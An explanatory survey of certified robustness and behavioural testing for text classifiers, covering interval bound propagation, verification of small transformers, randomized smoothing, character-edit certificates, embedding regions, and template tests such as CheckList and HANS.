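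This trick works only while the network still handles each word separately. Once it combines several words, there are again too many possible values to list, and only the boxes are manageable.

### Why not give similar words the same vector?

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would guarantee robustness without any proof, but chains of similar words would then give "good" and "bad" the same vector too, as described above. IBP avoids this because each proof concerns one original text and its immediate substitutes. Such chains still limit what any method can achieve. If a network kept its answer under every listed swap on every possible text, its answer could never change along a chain from "good" to "bad". An accurate classifier has to change its answer at some link, and it is not robust there. Perfect word-level robustness on all texts is therefore incompatible with accuracy for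 lists like these. The best possible outcome is that few real reviews lie close to the point where the answer changes.

In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,000 words, 24,389 have no substitutes on the lists. The box for each of these words is a single point, so the certificate covers no variation in them.

### Results on film reviews and inference

Jia and colleagues compared normal training, data augmentation with four randomly altered copies of each training text, and certified training with IBP. They then attacked the networks with a version of the search program from Alzantot and colleagues and computed IBP certificates. The true robustness lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

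On 1,000 test reviews from IMDB, they got these percentages:

| Network | Training | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | normal | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Bag of words | data augmentation | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Bag of words | IBP | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| Convolutional | normal | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional | data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional | IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM | normal | 6.9 | 0.0 |
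| LSTM | data augmentation | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | IBP | 64.7 | 63.0 |

For the convolutional network with IBP training, the true figure is between 74.2 and 75.0 percent, so both methods of measurement are nearly exact. With data augmentation, it could be anywhere between 0.3 and 35.2 percent. A low certified accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, because the IBP limits may be loose.

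IBP training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89 to 81 percent. The IBP-trained network labelled only 86 percent of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the normal network got right on reviews it had never seen. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suspect that the substitutions add a lot of noise, and their examples make this plausible. In one review, "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" became "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie", and "ca n't wait till" became "could n't wait unless". A reader can still tell that the reviewer liked the film, but certified training requires the network to classify every such garbled version correctly.

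On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair. A bag-of-words network had 40.5 percent accuracy under attack with normal training and 75.0 percent with IBP, of which 72.7 was certified. IBP lowered its clean accuracy from 83 to 79 percent. A network with attention reached 73.7 percent accuracy under attack and 72.4 percent certified accuracy.

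On SNLI, data augmentation did nearly as well as IBP under attack, with 68.5 percent accuracy for the bag of words and 70.8 for the attention network. On IMDB it reached only about 35 percent, probably because the texts are longer. A film review can run to hundreds of words, and a handful of random copies cannot represent all the combinations of changes an attacker might choose. Jia and colleagues raised the number of copies to 64 on IMDB and still couldn't reach high robustness. IBP's advantage in these experiments is therefore largest where there are the most combinations.

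The errors that remained after certified training were also milder. When the attack flipped a correct answer from the IBP-trained convolutional network, the network had been more than 70 percent confident in that answer in only 14 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the normal network. Against the IBP-trained network, the attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed, whereas against the normal network it sometimes succeeded by combining many small changes, 15 of them in one review.

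Computing certificates after training is also fast. It took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack on the same reviews took more than 3 hours. During training, each pass through the data took two to four times as long as normal.

The LSTM did worst in the comparison, probably because the limits get looser as it works through a long review. IBP still allows an LSTM to remember distant words. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, and let the attacker replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. They certified all 1,000 test sequences, though none was longer than ten words.

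### A tighter shape for a few substitutions

A box allows every word to change at once, which is too loose if the attacker may change only two or three. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) replaces the box with a simplex, the shape spanned by a set of corner points, such as a triangle for three points. Its corners are the original sentence and every sentence that differs from it by one substitution.

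An affine function reaches its highest and lowest values over a simplex at the corners. Huang and colleagues therefore ran every corner through the first layer, recorded the extremes, and used ordinary intervals from there. In the example with "good", "nice" and "fine", the corners are the three words themselves. The first layer gives [0.4, 0.8] for h1 and exactly 0 for h2. The lower limit of h1 − 3·h2 is therefore 0.4, so the certificate, which failed with the box, now succeeds. The separate word layer of Jia and colleagues has the same effect here, but the simplex also works when the first layer already combines neighbouring words.

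For up to δ substitutions, Huang and colleagues stretch the simplex by a factor of δ:

new corner = original + δ × (sentence with one substitution − original)

A sentence with three substitutions is the average of three of these stretched corners, so it lies inside the region they span. The stretched corners no longer correspond to real sentences, so the bounds regain some slack as δ grows.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on SST, a set of short film reviews, and AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. They replaced words with synonyms from a paraphrase database, or characters with those on neighbouring keys to imitate typing errors. Because the texts were short and the changes few, they could also test every version, up to 1,436,026 for one SST text with three typing errors. The last figure in each cell is the accuracy under this exhaustive check, which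 is the exact robust accuracy.

| Training | SST, 3 synonyms: clean / attack / exhaustive | SST, 3 typos: clean / attack / exhaustive | AG News, 2 typos: clean / attack / exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 |
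| IBP | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

Adversarial training finds a harmful version of each text during training and teaches the network to classify it correctly. Of the defences against typing errors on SST, it had the highest accuracy under attack, at 74.9 percent. But its accuracy was only 25.8 percent in the exhaustive check, so the attack had overestimated its robustness by 49 points. The network had become robust to the versions that this attack tends to find. The IBP-trained network scored 73.1 percent on both tests.

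For synonyms, the case for IBP is much weaker. It beat adversarial training by 1.9 points in the exhaustive check but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Few of the SST words had many synonyms in the database, so the largest number of versions with three substitutions was 5,136, and a decent attack could find most of the harmful ones. Only the exhaustive check found that replacing "loudly" with "aloud" in "fails loudly in execution" turned a negative answer positive.

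The choice of word vectors also affected the proofs. Adjusting the vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart moves the corners of the simplex closer to each other, which tightens the limits. Huang and colleagues report that IBP could then verify up to 33.2 percent more examples, even for normally trained networks.

They expected the bounds to get looser in deeper networks, and this looseness proved a serious obstacle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT.

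### When "certified" means "attacked"

More recent papers on small networks still compare their methods with IBP. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report that an IBP-trained convolutional network has a clean accuracy of 81.7 percent on IMDB and scores about 76 percent under three attacks, much as in 2019. They criticize IBP as slow and overly conservative. Their own method, which limits how fast each output of the network can change when an input changes, had a clean accuracy of 90.2 percent and scored between 76.3 and 84.3 percent under attack. With this method, an LSTM that processes the text in both directions took 25 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with almost 5 minutes with IBP.

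Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3 percent as "certified robust accuracy", but it is the network's accuracy under one of three attacks, and the network did worse under the other two. Their method includes a mathematical bound that could yield certificates. However, they compare upper limits on robustness, which doesn't show that the method can prove more than IBP.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extends the method and uses "certified" in the same way, but it measures accuracy under attack only on examples that the network labelled correctly beforehand. On a collection of questions sorted by topic, its convolutional network scored 90.7 percent under one attack, with a clean accuracy of 63.3 percent. That is roughly 57 percent of all questions. The figures it lists for IBP (54.8 percent) and the 2025 method (67.3 percent) are identical to those in the earlier paper, which apparently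 counted all the sampled questions. Counted that way, the new network would score slightly above IBP and below the 2025 method.

### Inserting "not"

Like the ball, the set of texts covered by this kind of IBP certificate contains only texts with as many words as the original, so the set for "the movie was good" excludes "the movie was not good". A certificate for the original review therefore doesn't show whether the network classifies the negated one correctly. Jia and colleagues would like to handle insertions and deletions in future work.

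Adding insertions to the set would not solve the problem, because requiring one answer for the whole set would reward a network for ignoring "not". IBP can instead treat the negated sentence as a new original. Someone writes "the movie was not good" and labels it negative, and IBP then checks that the network also answers "negative" for "the film was not good", "the film was not nice" and every other combination. The resulting guarantee covers only the negated sentences that people have written and labelled, along with their word substitutions.

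Certified training doesn't prevent a network from learning about negation either, since the training reviews contain negated sentences with correct labels. It would take experiments to find out whether the network learns more or less about negation than a normally trained one.

A network can have high certified accuracy and still handle negation very poorly. The bag-of-words network averages the vectors of all the words in a review, so word order has no effect. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same average, so the network must give both the same label and get one of them wrong. Yet IBP certified this network on 68.9 percent of the film reviews, only about five points below the best network in the comparison.

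## How far proofs extend: transformers, edits and whole sentences

The IBP certificates of 2019 cover networks with only a few layers and texts with a fixed number of words. BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers, which stack many layers and let every word influence every other word in each layer. Extending proofs to transformers, and to edits beyond word substitution, has usually required a smaller network or a weaker guarantee.

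### Why the limits widen with depth

IBP gave no usable result for BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes this to bounds that grow exponentially with the number of layers.

For example, suppose a layer takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, IBP correctly places both outputs between −2 and 2. A second layer of the same kind adds and subtracts these outputs, which gives 2*a* and 2*b*. Both still lie between −2 and 2, but IBP treats the second layer's inputs as unrelated and gives limits of −4 and 4. The ratio between IBP's range and the true range doubles with every two layers, so after twelve layers the limits are 64 times as wide as the true range.

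Transformers make this worse through self-attention. A self-attention layer computes three vectors from each word's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key, uses softmax to turn the results into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. When one word varies, both factors in many of these products vary together. Every output also depends on every word, so uncertainty about "good" widens the limits for "the" and "movie" as well.

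### Linear bounds for small transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents what it describes as the first verification method for transformers. The method bounds each value in the network between two linear functions of the varying word vectors, whereas IBP bounds it between two fixed numbers. In the example above, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of *a* and *b*, so adding them gives exactly 2*a*.

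Products need an approximation. If *x* lies between ℓx and ux, and *y* between ℓy and uy, then

ℓy·x + ℓx·y − ℓx·ℓy ≤ x·y ≤ uy·x + ℓx·y − ℓx·uy

The left side holds because (x − ℓx)(y − ℓy) cannot be negative, and the right side because (x − ℓx)(uy − y) cannot be negative either. Suppose *x* and *y* both lie between 1 and 2 and always add up to 3. Their product then lies between 2 and 2.25. IBP gives limits of 1 and 4, whereas the linear bounds give 2 and 3 because they account for *y* falling as *x* rises.

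Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and three layers on Yelp reviews and on SST. They computed how far the vector of a single word could move in any direction without changing the answer. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary in that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer, which no correct certificate can exceed. The table gives averages of these distances.

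| Data | Layers | Nearest harmful word | Certified, linear bounds | Certified, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each added layer shrank the IBP radius by a factor of about 300 to 1,400, and the radius from the linear bounds by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.2. The nearest harmful word stayed at about the same distance, so the deeper networks were apparently no more fragile, just harder to prove robust. IBP might have done better if the networks had been trained for it, as those of Jia and colleagues were.

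These experiments were small. The networks had hidden vectors of 256 numbers, and Shi and colleagues removed part of a standard normalization step to make the bounds tighter. Each average comes from ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words. When the vectors of two words could change at once, the researchers used sentences of at most 16 words, and the radius for the three-layer Yelp network fell to 0.035. They left out BERT because it was "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

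The certified radii are at least informative about the model. SST includes human sentiment ratings of single words, so Shi and colleagues checked whether the words with the largest radii, which should affect the model's predictions least, were neutral. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly positive or negative), these words averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the words that the usual gradient method picked as least important.

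### Guarantees from a majority vote

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee without analyzing the inside of the network. It makes many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, runs the model on every copy and takes the most common answer. This whole procedure is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it rather than to the original model.

The guarantee works because two inputs that lie close together produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the votes cannot differ much. Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer gets a share *p* of the votes. The majority then stays the same for every input within a distance of

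R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and 90 percent of the votes, R is 1.28. The depth of the network does not appear in the formula.

Researchers can't measure the exact share, because that would take infinitely many copies, so they draw a sample and use a cautious lower estimate. For example, if 950 of 1,000 copies get the answer "positive", they use about 0.935 rather than 0.95. An unlucky sample can still make the estimate too high, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Casadio and colleagues point out that this kind of verification is not strictly sound, because it can occasionally declare a false claim true.

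The causal-intervention paper combines voting with IBP. Because swapping a word is not a small random shift, the system first passes the text through a shallow convolutional encoder. IBP can still give a usable limit on how far any combination of listed substitutions can move this encoder's output. The system adds the noise to that output, and BERT classifies the result. If the limit is no more than R, no combination of listed substitutions can change the majority answer.

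With 30,000 noisy copies per text and 99.9 percent confidence, this system reached a certified accuracy of 76.5 percent on IMDB and 90.6 percent on Yelp, using the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues. In the same comparison, a convolutional network trained with IBP reached 68.6 and 83.8 percent, and SAFER, an earlier method that votes over randomly substituted synonyms, reached 69.2 and 80.6 percent. Under a strong substitution attack, this system classified 78.3 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 5.7 percent for an ordinary BERT classifier.

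That is an advance on small convolutional networks, but certifying one text takes thousands of runs, and the set of edits hasn't grown. The system also scored 80.7 percent on Yelp under an attack that paraphrases sentences by changing their structure, but that result is not a proof of robustness to paraphrases.

### Voting with a commercial model

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the voting idea to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had no access to the model's vectors, so they randomize the words instead. Their method first has a language model shorten the input to its most informative words. It then makes 1,000 copies, keeping the words at randomly chosen positions in each and replacing the others with similar words. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and takes a majority vote over GPT-3.5's answers to only the largest group.

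The guarantee rests on counting. If someone changes *d* of the *n* words, the change should affect only those copies that keep at least one changed word. When each copy keeps *s* positions, the share of such copies is at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* positions out of *n*. With two possible answers, the majority is safe if

p − γ × Δ > 0.5

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often an affected copy gets a different answer.

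If each copy of a ten-word text keeps two words, changing one word affects 20 percent of the copies and changing two affects about 38 percent. With a cautious estimate of *p* = 0.85 and the worst-case assumption γ = 1, the left side is 0.65 for one changed word and 0.47 for two, so the certificate covers one change.

Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 examples from each of three datasets and certified an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best earlier method they tested, SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in hidden words, averaged 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92. Their program was also about 6.8 times faster, mainly because it looks up replacement words instead of generating them with a model.

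These radii seem better read as estimates than as guarantees, partly because Wang and colleagues set γ approximately equal to *p* instead of 1. This choice assumes that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy keeps a changed word. In the ten-word example, it raises the left side for two changed words to 0.53, so the certified radius doubles without any new evidence about the model.

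The proof also requires that two texts yield the same copy whenever all the words that differ between them are hidden. This is true if a blank replaces each hidden word, or if a program guesses the replacement from the remaining words. However, *CluCERT* takes its replacements mainly from WordNet, whose synonyms presumably depend on the hidden word. If "good" became "nice" and "bad" became "poor", the copies would differ even though both hide the changed word. In addition, the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, so it does not cover a change to the full text that makes the first step keep different words.

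Even if every assumption holds, the confidence level is 95 percent per example, so up to 100 of 2,000 certificates could be expected to be wrong, compared with 2 at the level used in the causal-intervention paper.

The formula also covers too many kinds of change. Wang and colleagues present their method as a defence against synonym substitution, but their definition counts changed words without restricting the new ones. A radius of 1 for "the movie was good" therefore guarantees the same answer for "the movie was bad". Replacing "three" with "four" in a mathematics problem also counts as a single change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the radii are lower on SST-2 because its short texts depend on a few emotional words. Low radii are appropriate in that case, since the radius should be zero when a review's verdict depends on one word.

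### Guarantees for most random changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, set a weaker requirement for accidental changes to a prompt, such as a different layout, typos, stray markup and characters that look like ordinary letters. Their certificate for an example allows some of the altered versions to fail, up to a rate that the tester chooses, which in their case is 10 percent.

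The calculation uses the margin, the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other. Random changes move the margin by some amount on average and scatter it around that average. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, says that at most a tenth of the outcomes lie more than √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations from their average. In simplified form, an example passes if

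margin > average loss + 3.2 × standard deviation

Suppose the changes lower the margin by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The threshold is then about 3.5, so an example with a margin of 4 passes and one with a margin of 3 fails. If the tester could cancel the average loss, the threshold would fall to about 2.5 and both would pass.

Zhou and colleagues do try to cancel the shift caused by the changes. They fit a simple linear model to predict the shift and subtract the prediction from the scores. This requires access to the model's internals but no full retraining. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks where the changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1 percent. The table shows the average percentage of examples certified before and after the correction.

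| Model | Layout changes: before / after | Text changes: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7.9 / 17.4 | 20.7 / 29.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 8.9 / 36.4 | 8.8 / 13.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 9.4 / 55.7 | 32.4 / 63.8 |

In a direct test, the models were nearly 100 percent accurate on altered versions of certified examples, so the certificates are conservative. The correction lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1 to 16 percent on average, depending on the model and the kind of change. Without it, most examples on these tasks have no certificate, even for changes that a reader would hardly notice.

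This guarantee is much weaker than the others. If a text has a million equally likely altered versions, an IBP certificate guarantees that none of them changes the answer. A certificate from a vote guarantees the same for the voting classifier, with a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error. A certificate with a failure rate of 10 percent still allows 100,000 wrong answers, so, like a high average, it suits accidental changes better than deliberate ones.

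### Inserting and deleting characters

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proves robustness to insertions and deletions for small networks that read text one character at a time. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For example, the distance between "good" and "god" is 1.

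Their method, LipsLev, computes a limit *G* on how much one edit can change the margin between the correct label and another label. If the margin is *m*, the answer cannot change within

k = m / G, rounded down

edits, taking the smallest result over the other labels. With a margin of 2.7 and *G* = 1, that is two edits. To obtain *G*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues find such a limit for each layer and multiply the limits together. Character edits make no sense for the vectors inside a network, so for the inner layers they use a related distance that compares sequences of vectors of different lengths. During training they divide each layer by its own limit, which keeps *G* at no more than 1.

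For each dataset, the table shows results in percent for the variant of the method with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. "Exhaustive" is the accuracy after trying every text at distance 1.

| Data | Clean | Exhaustive, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
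| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts. On the other datasets, the certificates prove much less than the exhaustive check but take far less time. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per AG News text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check, which tried up to 85,686 versions. An adapted form of IBP took slightly longer than the exhaustive check and proved less.

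All the networks had a single convolutional layer, and the constraint on training greatly reduced their accuracy. On SST-2, where always giving the same answer scores about 56 percent, similar networks trained without the constraint reached 86 to 89 percent but had no certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why the proofs do not yet extend to transformers. These models usually first group characters into larger units, so one edit can change the grouping, and standard self-attention has no overall limit like the one *G* provides.

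It is also doubtful whether anyone should want such a guarantee for film reviews, because small edits can reverse a review's meaning. Inserting "not" and a space takes four character edits, which is beyond the distances in the table. But replacing one letter turns "the film is now worth seeing" into "the film is not worth seeing", and inserting two turns "funny" into "unfunny". A certificate for the original review at distance 2 requires the answer "positive" in both cases. If a method counts whole words, inserting "not" is a single edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that uses randomized smoothing to cover insertions, deletions and reorderings of words.

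Whether a guarantee of unchanged output makes sense depends on the task. It suits topic classification on AG News, because an article about football remains a sports article after someone inserts "not". In sentiment analysis, the guarantee can require the same output for texts with opposite meanings, as does a ball that contains both "good" and "bad". Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that short texts were harder to certify, even in the exhaustive check, and suggest that one character matters more to the meaning of a short text. If so, some texts lack certificates because the network correctly changes its output when their meaning changes.

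### Regions built from whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues start from sentences with similar meanings rather than from a number of edits. An embedding turns each whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, so "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" become points in the same space even though they have different numbers of words. A second network then classifies the vector, for instance by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proof covers only this second network, so there is no need to trace the sentence through a deep language model.

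The proof needs a region of vectors, and choosing one involves a trade-off. Casadio and colleagues call a network more verifiable when the verifier can prove a larger share of its regions safe. They call a region generalisable when it also contains the vectors of sentences not used to build it. To measure this, they generate further rewrites and check whether their vectors fall inside the region. Small balls around known sentences are easy to verify but contain hardly any other sentences, while larger balls contain more but are harder to verify. In their experiments with balls, improving one measure made the other worse.

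Their alternative is to generate rewrites of a sentence, embed them all and draw a region around the resulting points. The convex hull is the tightest such region with flat sides and no dents, but computing it precisely is infeasible in many dimensions. A box with sides parallel to the axes is easy to compute but can contain a lot of empty space. If three rewrites lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), this box is a square with an area of 4, and its corner at (2, 0) is far from all of them. A rotated box can follow the diagonal and enclose the points with almost no empty area. Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason.

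These regions were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues compared the volumes of the two kinds of region to check whether size accounted for part of the improvement. They conclude that size explains some of the gain and the more precise shape explains the rest. Reporting only how many regions a verifier has proved safe can mislead, because shrinking the regions can raise that number while making the guarantee less useful.

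They also studied why robust training makes networks easier to verify. It might help because it uses more examples, because some of them are adversarial, or because the adversarial ones come from regions of similar meaning. To separate these explanations, they compared ordinary data augmentation, adversarial training inside balls, and adversarial training inside the regions built from rewrites. Both kinds of adversarial training repeatedly move a training vector in the direction that increases the network's error and bring it back whenever it leaves the ball or region. Training inside the rewrite regions generally worked best, and more sophisticated rewrites produced more verifiable networks without making the regions less generalisable.

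For the proofs they used Marabou, a complete verifier. Given enough time, it determines whether a region is safe, whereas a failed IBP certificate leaves the question open. This is possible because each ReLU has only two cases, and the network is a linear function within each combination of cases. Ten ReLU units have up to 1,024 combinations, and each additional unit can double the number. Marabou uses shortcuts, but Shi and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

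None of this ensures that a region contains only sentences with the right meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna, an open language model, rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will wrongly treat it as though it asks this. People can't find such cases by inspecting the region, because there is no way to turn an arbitrary vector back into a sentence.

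Casadio and colleagues call these cases embedding errors and propose reporting how common they are alongside the other two measures. To reduce these errors, they check the rewrites before building the regions, using human judges, the similarity of the sentence vectors, and ROUGE-N, which scores shared word sequences. The automatic checks seem weak where a small edit reverses the meaning, as Chiang and Lee's results on antonyms suggest. The human check therefore matters most, but it covers only the rewrites that the judges read.

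For the chatbot that must admit to being a machine, the proof guarantees that the network will recognise a user's question if the question's vector falls inside a verified region. A developer can check this for any particular question by computing its vector, but the proof does not cover unusual wordings whose vectors fall outside every region.

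## Sentence templates as tests of negation, syntax and reasoning

A template is a sentence with open slots and a known correct label. A program fills the slots from word lists to produce many test sentences. The tester controls the grammar, so they can test negation or word order directly. The results guarantee nothing about other sentences, whereas a proof about a region of vectors may cover sentences that nobody has read.

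### From one template to 27 sentences

"This [category] movie is not [very] [bad]" is a template of the kind La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use to test negation. Suppose each slot has three words:

| Slot | Words |
|---|---|
| [category] | action, horror, comedy |
| [very] | very, really, that |
| [bad] | bad, awful, terrible |

The program generates every combination, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences, from "This action movie is not very bad" to "This comedy movie is not that terrible". Every sentence negates a criticism, so all 27 have the label "positive" and nobody has to label them individually. With ten words per slot, the same template would produce 1,000 sentences.

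Because the sentences differ only in known ways, a tester can often find the cause of a failure. If a classifier gets only the nine sentences with "terrible" wrong, that word is probably the problem. If it gets all 27 wrong, the negation is more likely the cause. To confirm this, the tester can run the same template without "not", where the correct label is "negative". The word counter described earlier would get every sentence right without "not" and wrong with it.

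A mistake in a template or word list can put the wrong label on many sentences at once. "Not very bad" is faint praise, and some readers would call it neutral. Adding "scary" to the last list would produce "This horror movie is not very scary", which is a complaint.

### CheckList and negation in commercial systems

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned templates into a general method called CheckList. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often test a program by its outputs without looking at its code. The tester lists capabilities that a model needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and tries to write three types of test for each:

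- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. The template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment classifier should label negative.
- An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, and counts a changed answer as a failure.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should affect the answer in a known way. After the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, the sentiment score should not become more positive.

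Only the minimum functionality tests need labels. The others usually compare a model's answers before and after an edit, so testers can run them on unlabelled tweets. But they cannot replace the labelled tests, because a program that always gives the same answer would pass both of the tweet tests above.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to businesses. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews. The table shows failure rates in percent on four negation tests. The correct answer is "positive or neutral" for the sentences about food and the plane, "neutral" for the one about the aircraft and "negative" for the one about the pilot.

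| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| This aircraft is not private. | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

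Google's service also failed on 76.4 percent of sentences like "I didn't love the food". Trouble with vocabulary cannot explain most of these failures, because the commercial services failed on at most 15 percent of short sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives.

Negation does not explain most of the failures of BERT and RoBERTa on sentences like "This aircraft is not private", because the two models also failed on 94.6 and 81.8 percent of neutral sentences without negation. They had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

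Negation seemed to cause little trouble in real film reviews. About 18 percent of the SST-2 validation examples contain it, and BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5 and 93.9 percent of those correctly. A real review often contains other words that reveal the reviewer's opinion, so a model can label it correctly without working out what "not" applies to. The templates remove those clues, so they test negation better. But some template sentences, such as the one about the pilot, are ones few people would write, and a failure rate on them doesn't predict how often a service will misclassify what its customers write.

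Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study that gives some idea of how much the templates contribute. They gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group had no guidance, another had a list of capabilities, and a third had both the list and the template tools.

| Group | Cases per test | Serious faults found per person |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 7.3 | 2.2 |
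| List of capabilities | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 198.0 | 6.2 |

The people with templates wrote tests with about 40 times as many cases as those with only the list, but they found few additional faults (6.2 versus 5.5). With six people per group, that difference could be chance. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without templates sometimes tested the right concept with too few different examples to expose a fault. Even so, most of the improvement seems to have come from knowing what to test.

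### HANS: separating syntax from word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used templates to test how models reach their answers in natural language inference. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right just by noticing that the second sentence reuses words from the first. This shortcut fails if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but means that the judge paid the actor.

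Their test set, HANS, targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They trained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of inference examples, and it reached 84 percent accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test. In each example below, the heuristic wrongly predicts that the second sentence follows.

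| Heuristic | Assumption | Example of failure | BERT where the heuristic works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
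| Constituent | A sentence implies every complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues' separate scores for the two kinds of case matter because BERT's average for lexical overlap, about 55 percent, would have suggested that it was guessing. It in fact answered "follows" almost every time, as the heuristic predicts.

People found HANS fairly hard too. Three linguists averaged 97 percent accuracy, but online workers averaged 76 percent, compared with 92 percent for workers from the same platform on MNLI. The workers on HANS did about equally well when the second sentence follows from the first (75 percent) and when it doesn't (77 percent), so their mistakes don't seem to come from these heuristics.

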